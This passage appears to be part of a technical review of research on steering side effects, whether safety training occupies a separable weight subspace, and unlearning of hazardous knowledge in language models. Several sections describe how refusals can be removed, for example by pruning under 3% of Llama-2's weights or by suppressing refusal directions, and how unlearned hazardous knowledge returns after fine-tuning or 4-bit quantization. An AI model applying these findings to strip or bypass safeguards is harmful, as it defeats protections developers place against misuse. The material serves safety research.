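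The idea follows from a linear approximation. If steering adds α times a feature's direction d to the activation, then another feature in a later layer changes by about

α × (gradient of the later feature)·d

A direction that overlaps with many such gradients will disturb many features. Duan therefore took 300 features in each of four models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-8B, and measured how crowded each direction's neighbourhood was, how often the feature was active together with others, and how broadly its direction affected the scores for output tokens. For each model, Duan used these statistics in a regression to predict the measured side effects of features left out of the fitting.

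These statistics predicted side effects better than a feature's frequency or typical strength did, although the advantage was weaker in Gemma-2-2B. Duan then used the predictions to choose features and tested them on new text. The benefits differed between models:

- In GPT-2-small, the chosen features were more consistent and disturbed fewer others.
- In Pythia-70M, they were reliably more consistent, but the reduction in disturbance could have been chance.
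- In Llama-3.1-8B, they disturbed fewer features but were not reliably more consistent.
- In Gemma-2-2B, there was only a partial reduction in disturbance.

The best predictor of disturbance also differed between the two models. It was crowding in GPT-2-small and the effect on output scores in Pythia-70M, so a developer would have to fit the predictor again for each model.

Screening of this kind is useful when several features could serve the same purpose, but it helps little if a safety concept has only one suitable feature and steering that feature has side effects. The test measured changes in other features, which may not harm any ability that matters. It covered features that appear in ordinary encyclopedia text and left out those that were almost never active, which may include features for hazardous technical knowledge.

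### How far the results carry to larger models

Side effects were broadly consistent across sizes within one model family. In Qwen models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, Siu and colleagues found that suppressing refusal always affected social behaviours most. Cosine similarity was unrelated to refusal in the 3-billion-parameter model but strongly related to it in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Constrained ablation worked in models with up to 14 billion parameters.

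Differences between model families are a bigger obstacle. Steering against the same kind of hallucination shifted Gemma politically to the left and Llama to the right. Suppressing refusal made Llama much more explicitly biased but had a negligible effect on bias in Qwen. Because side effects vary this much across three small models, these results can't be used to predict the direction of a side effect in a frontier model. They do give reason to expect some side effects, and to look for them first in social behaviour and moral judgement.

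Frontier models often reason at length before answering and carry out tasks with many steps, whereas Siu and colleagues limited open-ended answers to 64 tokens and allowed no reasoning beforehand. A longer answer gives a steered model more chances to correct an error, but steering also disturbs the model at many more tokens. Llama's six-point loss in mathematics suggests that this disturbance can outweigh the benefit of extra chances to correct errors, at least in a small model.

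A convincing test on a frontier model would need to compare the steered model with the unsteered model and with the same model steered by random vectors of the same length. The random vectors would let researchers distinguish the effect of the concept from the effect of disturbing the activations at all. A test that compares steering methods should also match them on how strongly they change the target behaviour. Otherwise a method can appear to preserve other abilities only because it barely changes the model's behaviour.

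## Whether safety training occupies its own part of the weights

Fine-tuning a chat model, which means training it further on a narrower dataset, often weakens its refusals, even when the new data are harmless. If safety training had changed a separate part of the weights, developers could protect that part during fine-tuning or filter out later changes to it. The most thorough test of this idea found no such part among the candidates it examined. Other studies have changed a model's safety with little loss of ability, but that is possible even if safety and ability share weights.

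### Looking for a safety subspace

Let W₀ be a weight matrix before safety training and W_A the same matrix afterwards. The alignment update is Δ = W_A − W₀. Singular value decomposition writes Δ as a sum of simple terms, ordered by size:

Δ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The first k vectors u₁, …, u_k span the subspace in which safety training changed the layer's output most. If U has these vectors as its columns, any later fine-tuning update D splits into a part inside the subspace, UUᵀD, and a remainder. The hypothesis is that the part inside the subspace accounts for most of the update's effect on safety and little of its effect on anything else. Defences such as Safe LoRA depend on a version of this hypothesis.

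In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested the hypothesis on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 20,000 mathematics problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful requests with harmful answers. They then kept only the part of each update inside the subspace and measured accuracy on GSM8K mathematics problems and the harmfulness of answers to AdvBench requests on a scale from 1 to 5. As controls, they used k vectors chosen at random from the alignment update and the top k vectors of a random matrix.

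The subspace did not hold a larger share of the harmful update than of the useful one. For both updates, the share, measured by squared size, grew in proportion to k and was about the same as in the controls. The effects on behaviour, however, differed from those in the controls. The table, calculated from the published scores, shows the percentage of the full update's effect that remained when a quarter of the directions were kept. The "random" columns average the two controls.

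| Model | Maths gain: top quarter | Maths gain: random quarter | Rise in harm: top quarter | Rise in harm: random quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35 | 15 | 39 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43 | 21 | 46 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27 | 18 | 35 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 14 | 32 | 15 |
| Llama-2-7B | 40 | 30 | 36 | 10 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the top directions are ones along which any training has a large effect, whether useful or harmful. Four of the five models fit this conclusion. But in the three larger models, the top quarter of directions exceeded a random quarter by more for harm than for mathematics. In Llama-2-7B, it carried 3.6 times as much of the harm as a random quarter and only 1.3 times as much of the mathematics gain. The subspace may therefore be somewhat richer in safety-relevant directions. The mathematics figures are coarse, however, because the published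 scores are rounded to the nearest point and Qwen2.5-7B gained only seven points in total.

### Contaminated data and overlapping updates

A developer is more likely to face a dataset that is mostly useful but contains some harmful examples. The team therefore fine-tuned a model on a mix of 80% mathematics problems and 20% harmful examples, then tried to filter the harm out of the resulting update. They report that removing the top alignment directions reduced mathematics accuracy faster than removing random directions, but did not reduce harmfulness any faster.

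The accompanying table appears to describe the opposite operation, keeping the chosen directions, because accuracy and harmfulness both rise with the share of directions. The two effects still move together. Qwen2.5-3B started with 61% accuracy and a harmfulness score of 1.47, and the full update raised these to 73% and 1.99. The scores were 65% and 1.69 with the top half of the directions, and 64% and about 1.6 with random halves.

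These tests cover only subspaces taken from the alignment update. To look more widely, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the updates with one another. For each update they took the smallest set of top directions that accounted for a chosen share of its squared size. If Q₁ and Q₂ hold two such sets, of k₁ and k₂ directions, the overlap is

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

The overlap between two subspaces is 0 when they are perpendicular and 1 when one contains the other. For example, two 10-dimensional subspaces of a 100-dimensional space that share three directions and are otherwise perpendicular have an overlap of 0.3. The expected overlap for two random subspaces of the same size is 0.1.

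If safety had its own subspace, the alignment update and the harmful update should overlap most, because the first builds refusals and the second breaks them down. All pairs overlapped more than chance, but the alignment–harmful pair did not overlap most in any layer of any model. In the main comparison, the useful and harmful updates overlapped most. In versions made by training the models only on safe answers, the useful update was closest to the safety update.

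The results held for a small Llama model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. Filtering single layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B did not separate the effects either.

To compare activations, the team ran 5,000 mathematics prompts and 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful datasets through the models and applied the same overlap measure. Activations from the two harmful datasets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those from the mathematics prompts.

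### How much the null result rules out

The alignment update was a poor place to look for something specific to safety because it is the difference between a base model and a finished chat model, so it also includes the effects of training in following instructions. GSM8K accuracy rose from 21% in the base model to 47% in the chat model for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and from 5% to 20% for Llama-2-7B. Given these gains, it is unsurprising that the update's top directions help with mathematics.

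The versions trained only on safe answers avoid this problem, but they were not very safe. Llama-2-7B scored 3.54 for harmfulness after that training, compared with 4.27 for the base model and 1.74 for the ordinary chat model. Such a weak safety update may not show which part of the weights strong safety training would change.

The overlap measure can also miss a small safety subspace. One direction out of 200 can change the overlap by at most 0.005, yet a single direction in activation space is enough to control refusal.

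Subspace overlap can also miss differences between harmful and harmless prompts in activation space. Suppose all prompts vary widely along the same 20 directions, while harmful prompts have a value of +1 along a 21st and harmless prompts have −1. A linear classifier separates the two groups perfectly, but they span the same subspace, because a subspace that contains a direction also contains its opposite. High overlap is therefore compatible with other researchers' finding that linear classifiers detect harm accurately.

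Ponkshe and colleagues accept that steering along a direction can control refusal in a particular model. They dispute the stronger claim that a subspace encodes safety alone and survives further training. They also limit their findings to linear subspaces. A nonlinear network could process harmful and harmless requests with the same weights and still treat the requests differently, because some of its units switch on only for certain inputs. A fixed projection of the weights would not reveal that separation.

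### Small regions that refusal depends on

In an earlier study, *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) had found what looked like a separate safety region in Llama-2 chat models. They scored the weights by their importance for refusing harmful requests and for general tasks, then looked for weights that mattered only for refusal. Removing these weights, less than 3% of the total, made the 7-billion-parameter model comply with nearly all harmful requests, while its average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally. Removing about 2.5% of the directions in each weight matrix had a similar effect.

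Without the subtraction step, which spares weights that general tasks also need, removing the weights most important for refusal reduced accuracy to about 35%. So the most important safety weights were shared with general tasks, and the separate region was what remained after excluding them.

Freezing the weights important to safety also did little to preserve it during fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instructions, the model complied with 94% of harmful requests, compared with 89% when about two-thirds of the weights, chosen for their importance to safety, were frozen. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism. Later studies of safety neurons and safety layers reported that freezing did preserve safety, and the disagreement is unresolved.

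*Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such methods find the same region each time. The team applied four methods to ten sets of harmful requests and divided the number of components common to all ten regions by the number in at least one. For the scoring methods that Wei and colleagues used, this ratio was between 0.28 and 0.72. It fell to between 0.15 and 0.37 when the team excluded components that general tasks also used. A method based on small add-on weight matrices had a ratio of 0.01 on one model. The team could not reproduce the final step of the fourth method, which looks for whole safety layers.

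Li, Su and colleagues infer that current methods do not find a stable region that is independent of the dataset. But comparing ten regions at once is a demanding test. In one case, the weights common to all ten regions made up 18% of the weights that appeared in at least one. If the regions were of equal size, between 18% and 69% of each was common to all of them. Ten random selections of 1% of the weights would have almost nothing in common, so the results are consistent with a shared core and a boundary that depends on the data. Li, Su and colleagues allow for a region without a precise boundary, and they describe their work as a diagnosis of the methods' consistency, not a refutation of their usefulness. They did not test whether the shared core alone controls refusal.

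### Training safety around general ability

Instead of locating safety in a finished model, developers can constrain safety training so that it avoids general ability. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, compute the gradients of the loss on small sets of general examples and remove those directions from each safety gradient g:

g → g − U(Uᵀg)

The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the general gradients. The step is the same perpendicular step described earlier for unlearning, applied to safety training. Among all steps that leave the general loss unchanged to first order, it reduces the safety loss fastest. In the main experiments, U had only two columns, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness.

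The table compares the original models with the same models after safety training, with and without the projection. Higher scores are better throughout. StrongReject and WildChat measure safety, and SimpleQA tests short factual answers.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B: original | Standard | Projected | Qwen2.5-7B: original | Standard | Projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
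| WildChat | 15.8 | 59.4 | 45.8 | 16.0 | 65.8 | 63.6 |
| IFEval | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| SimpleQA | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| MMLU | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |

In Qwen, the projection prevented almost all of the loss in instruction following (IFEval) and reduced safety only slightly, but general knowledge (MMLU) fell further than with standard training. In Llama, it prevented about 60% of the IFEval loss, and the model ended up less safe.

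Protection depended on which directions the team chose and how recently they had computed them. When they trained Qwen with DPO alone, SimpleQA accuracy was 1.6% without the projection and 3.4% when they recomputed the directions every five steps. When they computed the directions only at the start, accuracy was 1.5%, so the protection had disappeared. This result is evidence against a fixed general-ability subspace that a developer could find once and avoid. Sun and colleagues claim only local, first-order preservation.

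*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses a related constraint on activations. The weight change Δ must satisfy ΔK = 0, where the columns of K are a layer's inputs on general text. If W is the layer's original weight matrix, then (W + Δ)K = WK, so the layer's output on those inputs doesn't change.

### Confining the change to fifty tokens

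Another way to confine the change is through the model's outputs. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) add a refusal direction to the model's activations, which produces a "teacher" that refuses everything. They find the 50 tokens whose probability this raises most consistently, including words such as "illegal" and "unethical". They then train the original model to match the teacher on 100 harmful requests, counting only the differences on those 50 tokens. This training can still change weights anywhere in the model.

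The table compares the method with the null-space method of Niu and colleagues on two measures, the average percentage of harmful requests that succeeded across seven benchmarks and the average score on five tests of general ability.

| Model | Harmful: original | Null space | SafeSteer | General: original | Null space | SafeSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.9 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 71.7 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
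| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6 | 4.7 | 1.5 | 68.9 | 68.9 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3 | 5.4 | 4.1 | 63.6 | 63.2 | 62.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 63.6 | 63.1 | 63.2 |

The null-space method preserved ability in all four models but improved safety in only one, so its small side effects in the other three are weak evidence of separability. SafeSteer clearly improved safety in both Qwen models. However, all four models were already fairly safe, and a small correction is less likely to damage ability than safety training from scratch.

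Restricting the loss to 50 tokens kept average mathematics and coding scores 0.4 to 3.9 points higher than using the whole vocabulary did. Scores for open-ended instructions still fell by one to two points in every model. None of the twelve benchmarks measures refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous, where a model trained on an indiscriminate teacher seems most likely to get worse.

### A safety subspace built from sparse features

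Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, argue that safety has a recoverable subspace, but that finding it requires sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They select the SAE features whose average activation differs most between safe and unsafe responses, and use the span of those features' directions as the starting point for LoRA. LoRA is an efficient form of fine-tuning that adds a product of two thin matrices, BA, to a frozen weight matrix. The columns of B determine which output directions the update can affect.

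Their theorem assumes that r features distinguish safe from unsafe responses. It measures the error of an estimated subspace as ‖P̂ − P‖, where P̂ and P project onto the estimated and true subspaces. A difference in means gives one vector inside the true subspace, so

‖P̂ − P‖² = 1 + r − 2 = r − 1

The error is therefore √(r − 1), however much data there is. For the SAE method the error is at most

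2√r·ν / (σ₀ − √r·ν)

where ν is the error in each feature's direction and σ₀ is smaller when the true directions are closer to being linearly dependent. With r = 4, ν = 0.05 and σ₀ = 0.5, the bound is 0.5, compared with 1.73 for the difference in means.

The gap arises because one vector cannot span r dimensions, although Wang and colleagues attribute it to entanglement. The error would be the same if every feature had its own perpendicular direction. Computing a separate difference for each kind of harm could reduce it. The theorem also assumes that each relevant concept has its own SAE feature and that no other concept differs on average between safe and unsafe responses. Topic usually does differ, so the theorem assumes much of the separation a developer would want to establish.

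With this method, 99.6% of Gemma-2-9B's responses were safe, compared with 92.4% for ordinary LoRA, and its general ability score was 0.404, compared with 0.350. But the improvement didn't come from keeping the model inside the subspace. On Gemma-2-2B, starting from the subspace gave 96.8% safe responses, and adding a penalty for leaving it lowered this to 95.2%. The subspace also shifted during training. These results support the subspace as a good starting point for safety training, but they don't show that safety is stored there.

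### Small side effects and shared weights

Changing a model's safety behavior with little loss of capability doesn't imply that the two are stored in separate weights. Suppose a model's general ability depends on w₁ + w₂ and its tendency to refuse depends on w₁ − w₂. Raising w₁ by 1 and lowering w₂ by 1 increases w₁ − w₂ by 2 and leaves general ability unchanged, even though ability and refusal each depend on both weights. Freezing or deleting either weight would affect both ability and refusal.

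Directions like this are easy to find in a large model. Sun and colleagues ruled out two directions in a space with more than seven billion dimensions, which left an enormous number of ways to improve safety. Success therefore depends mainly on whether the protected examples represent the abilities that matter, and it gives little information about where earlier safety training changed the weights.

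The evidence for separate storage would be stronger if deleting a region removed only safety, and if safety survived later training that didn't change that region. The regions that Wei and colleagues found came close to meeting the first condition but failed the second. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that either condition holds, so some researchers train models from the start to store chosen knowledge in chosen weights.

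## What unlearning hazardous knowledge does to nearby knowledge

Most developers start with a model that has already learned the hazardous material, so they have to remove that knowledge. Some unlearning methods bring a model's score on hazardous questions close to chance but destroy much of its general knowledge. Others seem to do little damage on broad tests, but more targeted tests show gaps in harmless knowledge of related subjects, and the hazardous knowledge can often return.

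Hazardous knowledge is harder to isolate than refusal because it shares facts with useful subjects. How a virus enters human cells matters to someone designing a vaccine and to someone trying to make the virus spread more easily. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) gives the example of Botox, which doctors use to treat migraine but an attacker could use as a weapon. A model that forgets a shared fact becomes less useful for both purposes, however it represented the fact. Better separation can help only with material that mainly serves one purpose, such as instructions for turning a toxin into a weapon.

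Models also seem to store facts differently from behaviours. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, review evidence that chat training substantially changes refusal directions but mostly preserves the locations where a model stores facts. When they applied an objective designed for hazardous knowledge to toxic language, toxicity fell by only 2–3%, compared with 6–24% for an objective designed for toxicity. Results about refusal or toxicity directions may therefore not apply to knowledge.

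### The WMDP test

Researchers usually measure hazardous knowledge with WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. According to *ICCU* (2026), it has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. To check whether unlearning damages other knowledge, they compare scores on MMLU, which has roughly 14,000 questions in 57 subjects.

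A lower WMDP score is not always better. For *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), researchers read 128 of the cybersecurity questions and judged 20 of them harmless, including one about which command changes a file's permissions. Their model scored 58% before unlearning. If it kept that accuracy on the harmless questions and guessed on the rest, it would score

(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20)/128 ≈ 30%

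A score of 25% would therefore suggest that it had also lost some ordinary computing knowledge.

MMLU has a different weakness because it averages over 57 subjects. Suppose the subjects are equally large, and a model's accuracy falls from 58% to 25%, which is chance level, in two of them and stays the same in the others. The overall score then falls by only 1.2 points.

### Gradient ascent and RMU

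Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. The model reads a passage from the forget set, and the loss L measures how poorly it predicted each token. Ordinary training would change the weights θ to reduce this loss. Gradient ascent increases it:

θ → θ + η∇L

Here η is the step size, and the method repeats this update over the forget set. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct token, so it grows without limit as p approaches zero. Gradient ascent therefore has no natural stopping point, and it can damage weights that the model also needs for grammar or ordinary biology. Gradient difference is meant to reduce this damage by training normally on the retain set at the same time. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the forget set as examples of bad answers and steers the model away from them.

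Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) sets a target for the model's activations instead of its predictions. It first picks a random unit vector u and keeps it fixed. It then trains the model to minimise

forget loss = average of ‖h − c·u‖² over forget-set tokens

retain loss = average of ‖h − h₀‖² over retain-set tokens

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

In these formulas, h is the activation in the model being trained and h₀ is the activation in a frozen copy of the original. The number c scales the target vector c·u, and α sets how strongly training preserves the original activations on the retain set. After training, a hazardous passage should produce an activation close to c·u, which contains little information about the passage for later layers to use.

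The retain set is often WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. RMU then does little to protect specialist topics that few of those articles cover. A harmless virology question may produce activations more like those of the forget set than those of a typical article, and training may push these activations towards u as well.

### What forgetting cost on Zephyr-7B

*Module-Aware Parameter-Efficient Machine Unlearning on Transformers* (Bao, Lou and colleagues, 2025) compared several unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model. The last two columns, calculated from the paper's scores, show how much of the model's original advantage over guessing each method removed.

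| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU | Biology advantage lost | MMLU advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.7% | 44.5% | 58.5% | – | – |
| Gradient ascent | 26.8% | 33.0% | 40.8% | 95% | 53% |
| Gradient difference | 33.7% | 37.1% | 45.3% | 78% | 39% |
| NPO | 45.4% | 40.5% | 49.0% | 49% | 28% |

Gradient ascent removed nearly all the measurable biology knowledge, along with half of the model's general knowledge. The other two methods did less damage but left more of the hazardous knowledge. Bao and colleagues also tried updating only the 10% of modules they judged most relevant. With gradient ascent, the model then scored 27.3% on biology and 41.5% on MMLU, almost the same trade-off.

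Estimates of how much RMU lowers Zephyr's MMLU score differ. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) tested a published RMU version of the model and found that the score had fallen only from 58.5% to 57.4%. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reported a fall from 60.8% to 42.4%. The second paper concentrated on MMLU topics similar to biosecurity and cybersecurity, where more damage is likely. Differences in training settings may also have contributed to the gap.

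### Lower measured costs in 2026

The best methods of 2026 try to confine changes to directions that retained text hardly uses. Wang and colleagues insert an extra matrix into several middle layers that can change activations only along such directions. On the larger Yi-34B, biology scores fell from 75.3% to 45.2% and cybersecurity scores from 49.7% to 27.4%, while MMLU fell only from 72.6% to 71.0%. But RMU also reduced MMLU only slightly on this model, to 70.6%, while lowering biology to 51.2% and cybersecurity to 29.0%, so model size may explain more of the small MMLU loss than the new method does. On Zephyr-7B, the low-rank version of the new method still lowered MMLU by 11.5 points.

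Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, look for the modules that matter to hazardous answers by swapping activations between matched hazardous and harmless prompts and measuring how the answers change. They then remove the directions that distinguish the two kinds of prompt, except for any part that overlaps with directions used for general text. On Qwen3-8B, the average WMDP score fell from 62.1% to 38.9%, and the model kept 95.8% of its performance on general tests. With gradient ascent, the WMDP score was similar, but the model kept only 87.4% of its general performance.

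Das and Roy suppressed much of the hazardous knowledge measured by WMDP with relatively little loss of general performance, but suppressing more of it did far more damage per point. With 1% of the weights editable, the WMDP score fell by 20.9 points, to 41.2%, and the model lost 3.9% of its general performance. With 5% editable, the WMDP score fell by only another 2.4 points, while general performance fell by a further 4.3 points.

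Success also varied between models. Atil and colleagues modified RMU to match the direction of activations but not their length. This version had the best trade-off on three of four models, but its combined score on Llama-3.1-8B was zero. Given their formula, MMLU accuracy almost certainly fell to about chance.

### Knowledge holes

The general tests used in these studies include few questions near the forget set. Ko and colleagues searched for harmless questions that a model answered well before unlearning but badly afterwards. They call such a question a knowledge hole if it is well formed and the forget set does not contain its answer.

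They searched in two ways. For "adjacent" knowledge, a language model took keywords from the forget set and wrote harmless questions about them. If a harmful text described mixing two chemicals, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. This search did not use the unlearned model's answers, so it did not favour questions that the model failed.

For "latent" knowledge, the team used reinforcement learning to train a question-writing model to find failures. A judge gave it 10 points for a valid question that drew a gibberish answer, fewer points for one that drew a better answer and none for an invalid question. Additional rewards encouraged variety. Another model then removed invalid questions and those that the forget set could help answer. For RMU, this left 105 of 1,000 adjacent questions. The team filtered 1,627 latent questions in the same way and removed near-duplicates,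 which left 75.

The next table shows average answer quality before and after unlearning, on a scale from 1 to 10. The percentages are the shares of answers that scored 1 after unlearning, typically because they were incomplete or gibberish. The RMU results are for Zephyr-7B after unlearning biology texts. The other methods combine forgetting with protection for retained data, and their results are for Mistral-7B after unlearning 50 harmful examples about subjects such as drugs and weapons.

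| Method | Adjacent questions | Latent questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 7.3 → 3.5 (38.5%) | 5.9 → 1.1 (89.4%) | 53.5% → 51.2% |
| GAKL | 7.3 → 2.3 (75.2%) | 6.1 → 1.1 (89.4%) | 53.5% → 51.6% |
| NPOGD | 7.3 → 3.7 (31.7%) | 6.2 → 1.2 (82.3%) | 53.5% → 53.6% |
| RMU | 7.8 → 4.5 (45.7%) | 7.7 → 1.0 (98.7%) | 58.5% → 57.4% |

The RMU model could no longer give a coherent answer about how virology relates to molecular biology, medicine and biochemistry. Scores on another benchmark, TruthfulQA, rose for the three methods used on Mistral, probably because their retain set included the benchmark's questions.

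The 98.7% figure covers only the latent questions, which were in the test because the search had already found that the RMU model failed them, so it doesn't show how often the model fails harmless questions in general. The adjacent questions are better evidence of how common the damage was near the forget set, and the RMU model gave the lowest-quality answer to 48 of those 105 questions. For RMU, the latent questions were also similar in meaning to the adjacent ones, so they are weak evidence of damage to unrelated subjects.

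A model that had only lost a fact would be more likely to give a fluent but wrong answer, or to answer "I don't know", than to produce gibberish. With RMU, the gibberish may come from activations that training has pushed towards the random vector. If so, the harmless knowledge could still be in the weights, but the model could not use it.

Attempts to repair the model support this interpretation. Ko and colleagues trained the LLMU model on the harmless questions it had failed. Training that minimised a divergence between output distributions restored the average adjacent score to 7.2, but 90% of responses on the forget set became harmful again. Ordinary training restored the score to 7.5 and brought back only 10% of the harm, but a new search still found questions that the model failed.

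Another experiment added the failed questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning. Over three rounds, harmful responses stayed at zero, but the average adjacent score went from 3.5 to 6.1, then 2.4, then 4.7. After each round, the search found new questions, and the model gave the lowest-quality answer to 87–95% of them.

### Tests for dual-use subjects

*BLUR* (2025) introduced a benchmark that combines a question about material the model should have forgotten with an unrelated one it should still answer. It also inserts forbidden terms into harmless questions. Unlearning methods failed even on simple combinations, which suggests that testing the two kinds of question separately makes the methods look more selective than they are.

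For *ConceptGuard*, Kale and Harris (2026) built a benchmark of 2,583 pairs, each containing a harmful and a harmless use of the same concept. The pairs cover 68 concepts, such as encryption and chemical synthesis. They fine-tuned models on both halves of each pair and then tried to make them unlearn the harmful half. Judges scored responses for helpfulness and harmfulness, and the "separation" score is helpfulness minus harmfulness. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

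| Version of the model | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Fine-tuned on both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Then gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Then SimNPO (a form of NPO) | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Then RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Fine-tuned on harmless answers and refusals | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuned on harmless answers only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

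The last row shows that a model can learn the harmless uses without learning to give the harmful answers. The unlearning methods achieved only part of that separation. However, Llama rarely gave harmful answers before fine-tuning, so the low harmfulness in the last two rows may partly reflect refusals it had already learned rather than ignorance. RMU did better on larger Qwen models, with separation rising from 0.26 at 3 billion parameters to 0.53 at 32 billion.

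Kale and Harris found that separation depended more on the concept and the model than on the method. Automation was among the easiest concepts to separate for three of the four methods on one model and among the hardest for all four on another. They excluded inherently malicious subjects such as bioterrorism, so the results mostly concern harms such as fraud and disinformation. GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful answers and GPT-5 the harmless ones, so differences in writing style may also have helped the models separate the two.

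### Protecting the neighbouring subject

One response is to protect closely related material as well as general text. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, records activations on harmless questions from the same domain and finds the directions that account for 95% of their squared size. The method then blocks any weight change that would act along those directions. In the last quarter of the layers, the blocked directions took up only 8% of the dimensions on average, which seems to leave plenty of room for unlearning.

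On Qwen3.5-4B, compliance with harmful requests from ConceptGuard fell from 22.5% to 3.9%, and the model still answered every harmless request. But its WMDP cybersecurity score fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. On Granite-4.2-3B, that score fell from 38.4% to 28.1%, but MMLU also fell, from 52.4% to 32.3%. Measured by its advantage over guessing, Granite lost 77% of its hazardous knowledge and 73% of its general knowledge. When Ronchetti protected more directions, the model kept more of both kinds of knowledge.

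Granite still complied with 99.8% of the harmless questions, but this measure counts any answer that isn't a refusal, even a wrong one, so it missed the damage that MMLU revealed. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers models towards refusing and does not erase the facts. Results for SmolLM3-3B support this, as that model hardly ever refused harmful requests before or after unlearning.

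### What counts as unlearning

Whether a lost ability counts as damage depends on what unlearning is supposed to achieve. In *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue for a strict definition, under which an unlearned model should be approximately indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on the same data without the part to be forgotten.

This definition implies that unlearning F should also remove any ability that the model gained from F and would not have learned from the remaining data. Suppose F is a collection of worked mathematical solutions that a developer used without permission, and training on them made the model better at mathematics in general. A model that refuses to reproduce the solutions but keeps the improvement has not unlearned F. Similarly, if a model learned to interpret genetic data only because its training data included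 a set of virology papers, losing that skill would be part of successfully unlearning the papers rather than collateral damage.

Yoon and colleagues distinguish unlearning in this sense from suppression, which makes certain outputs less likely but can leave the underlying ability in place. They classify gradient ascent and NPO as suppression. They classify RMU as obfuscation because it makes answers unreliable without matching what a retrained model would do. They say WMDP measures whether a capability is suppressed, since its definition of success doesn't refer to any specific part of the training data. They accept that suppression can be enough when the aim is only to control what users see.

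A developer worried about weapons may not want unlearning to match a model retrained without F. If hazardous facts also appear in ordinary textbooks, the retrained model would still know them. The developer would also prefer to keep useful skills that came from F. But the retrained model is a valuable reference because it shows which abilities the remaining data can support. If an unlearning method does more damage than leaving out F would, the extra losses are avoidable.

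An unlearned model can score about the same as a model retrained without the forgotten data and still differ from it. In one test, Wang and colleagues removed 5% of a set of fictional authors from a small model and compared it with a model retrained without them. The low-rank version of their method scored 0.44 for reproducing the forgotten answers, compared with 0.43 for the retrained model, and the two were almost equal in general ability. But a statistical test comparing the probabilities they gave to right and wrong answers still found a difference between them (p ≈ 10⁻⁷).

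### Removed or hidden?

Much of the knowledge that unlearning appears to remove comes back after further training, sometimes even on harmless data. Das and Roy found that their method slowed recovery, but strong enough fine-tuning still restored part of the hazardous capability.

Compressing a model can also restore knowledge that unlearning removed. To save memory, developers often store each weight in four bits, which allows only 16 values. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found in *Forgetting That Sticks* that this raised hazardous-knowledge scores by up to 5–7 points after gradient-based unlearning. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest storage values are about 0.00084 apart, while they estimate that unlearning spread over all the weights changes each one by only a few millionths. Most weights therefore round to the same value as they did before unlearning.

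The paper's method changes about 3% of the weights and makes each change at least as large as the smallest gap between storage values. The score on hazardous knowledge fell by a further 4 points after compression, and MMLU stayed within 3 points of the original. But the storage values are unevenly spaced, so a weight in one of the wider gaps could still round back to its old value.

A method can also do little damage to other capabilities without removing any hazardous knowledge. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a way to redirect activations while the model runs, without changing its weights. On Zephyr-7B, this lowered the WMDP cybersecurity score from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to guessing, while MMLU fell only from 58.9% to 58.1%. The weights still contained all the hazardous knowledge, so the small drop in MMLU doesn't show whether anyone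 could remove that knowledge without damaging related knowledge.

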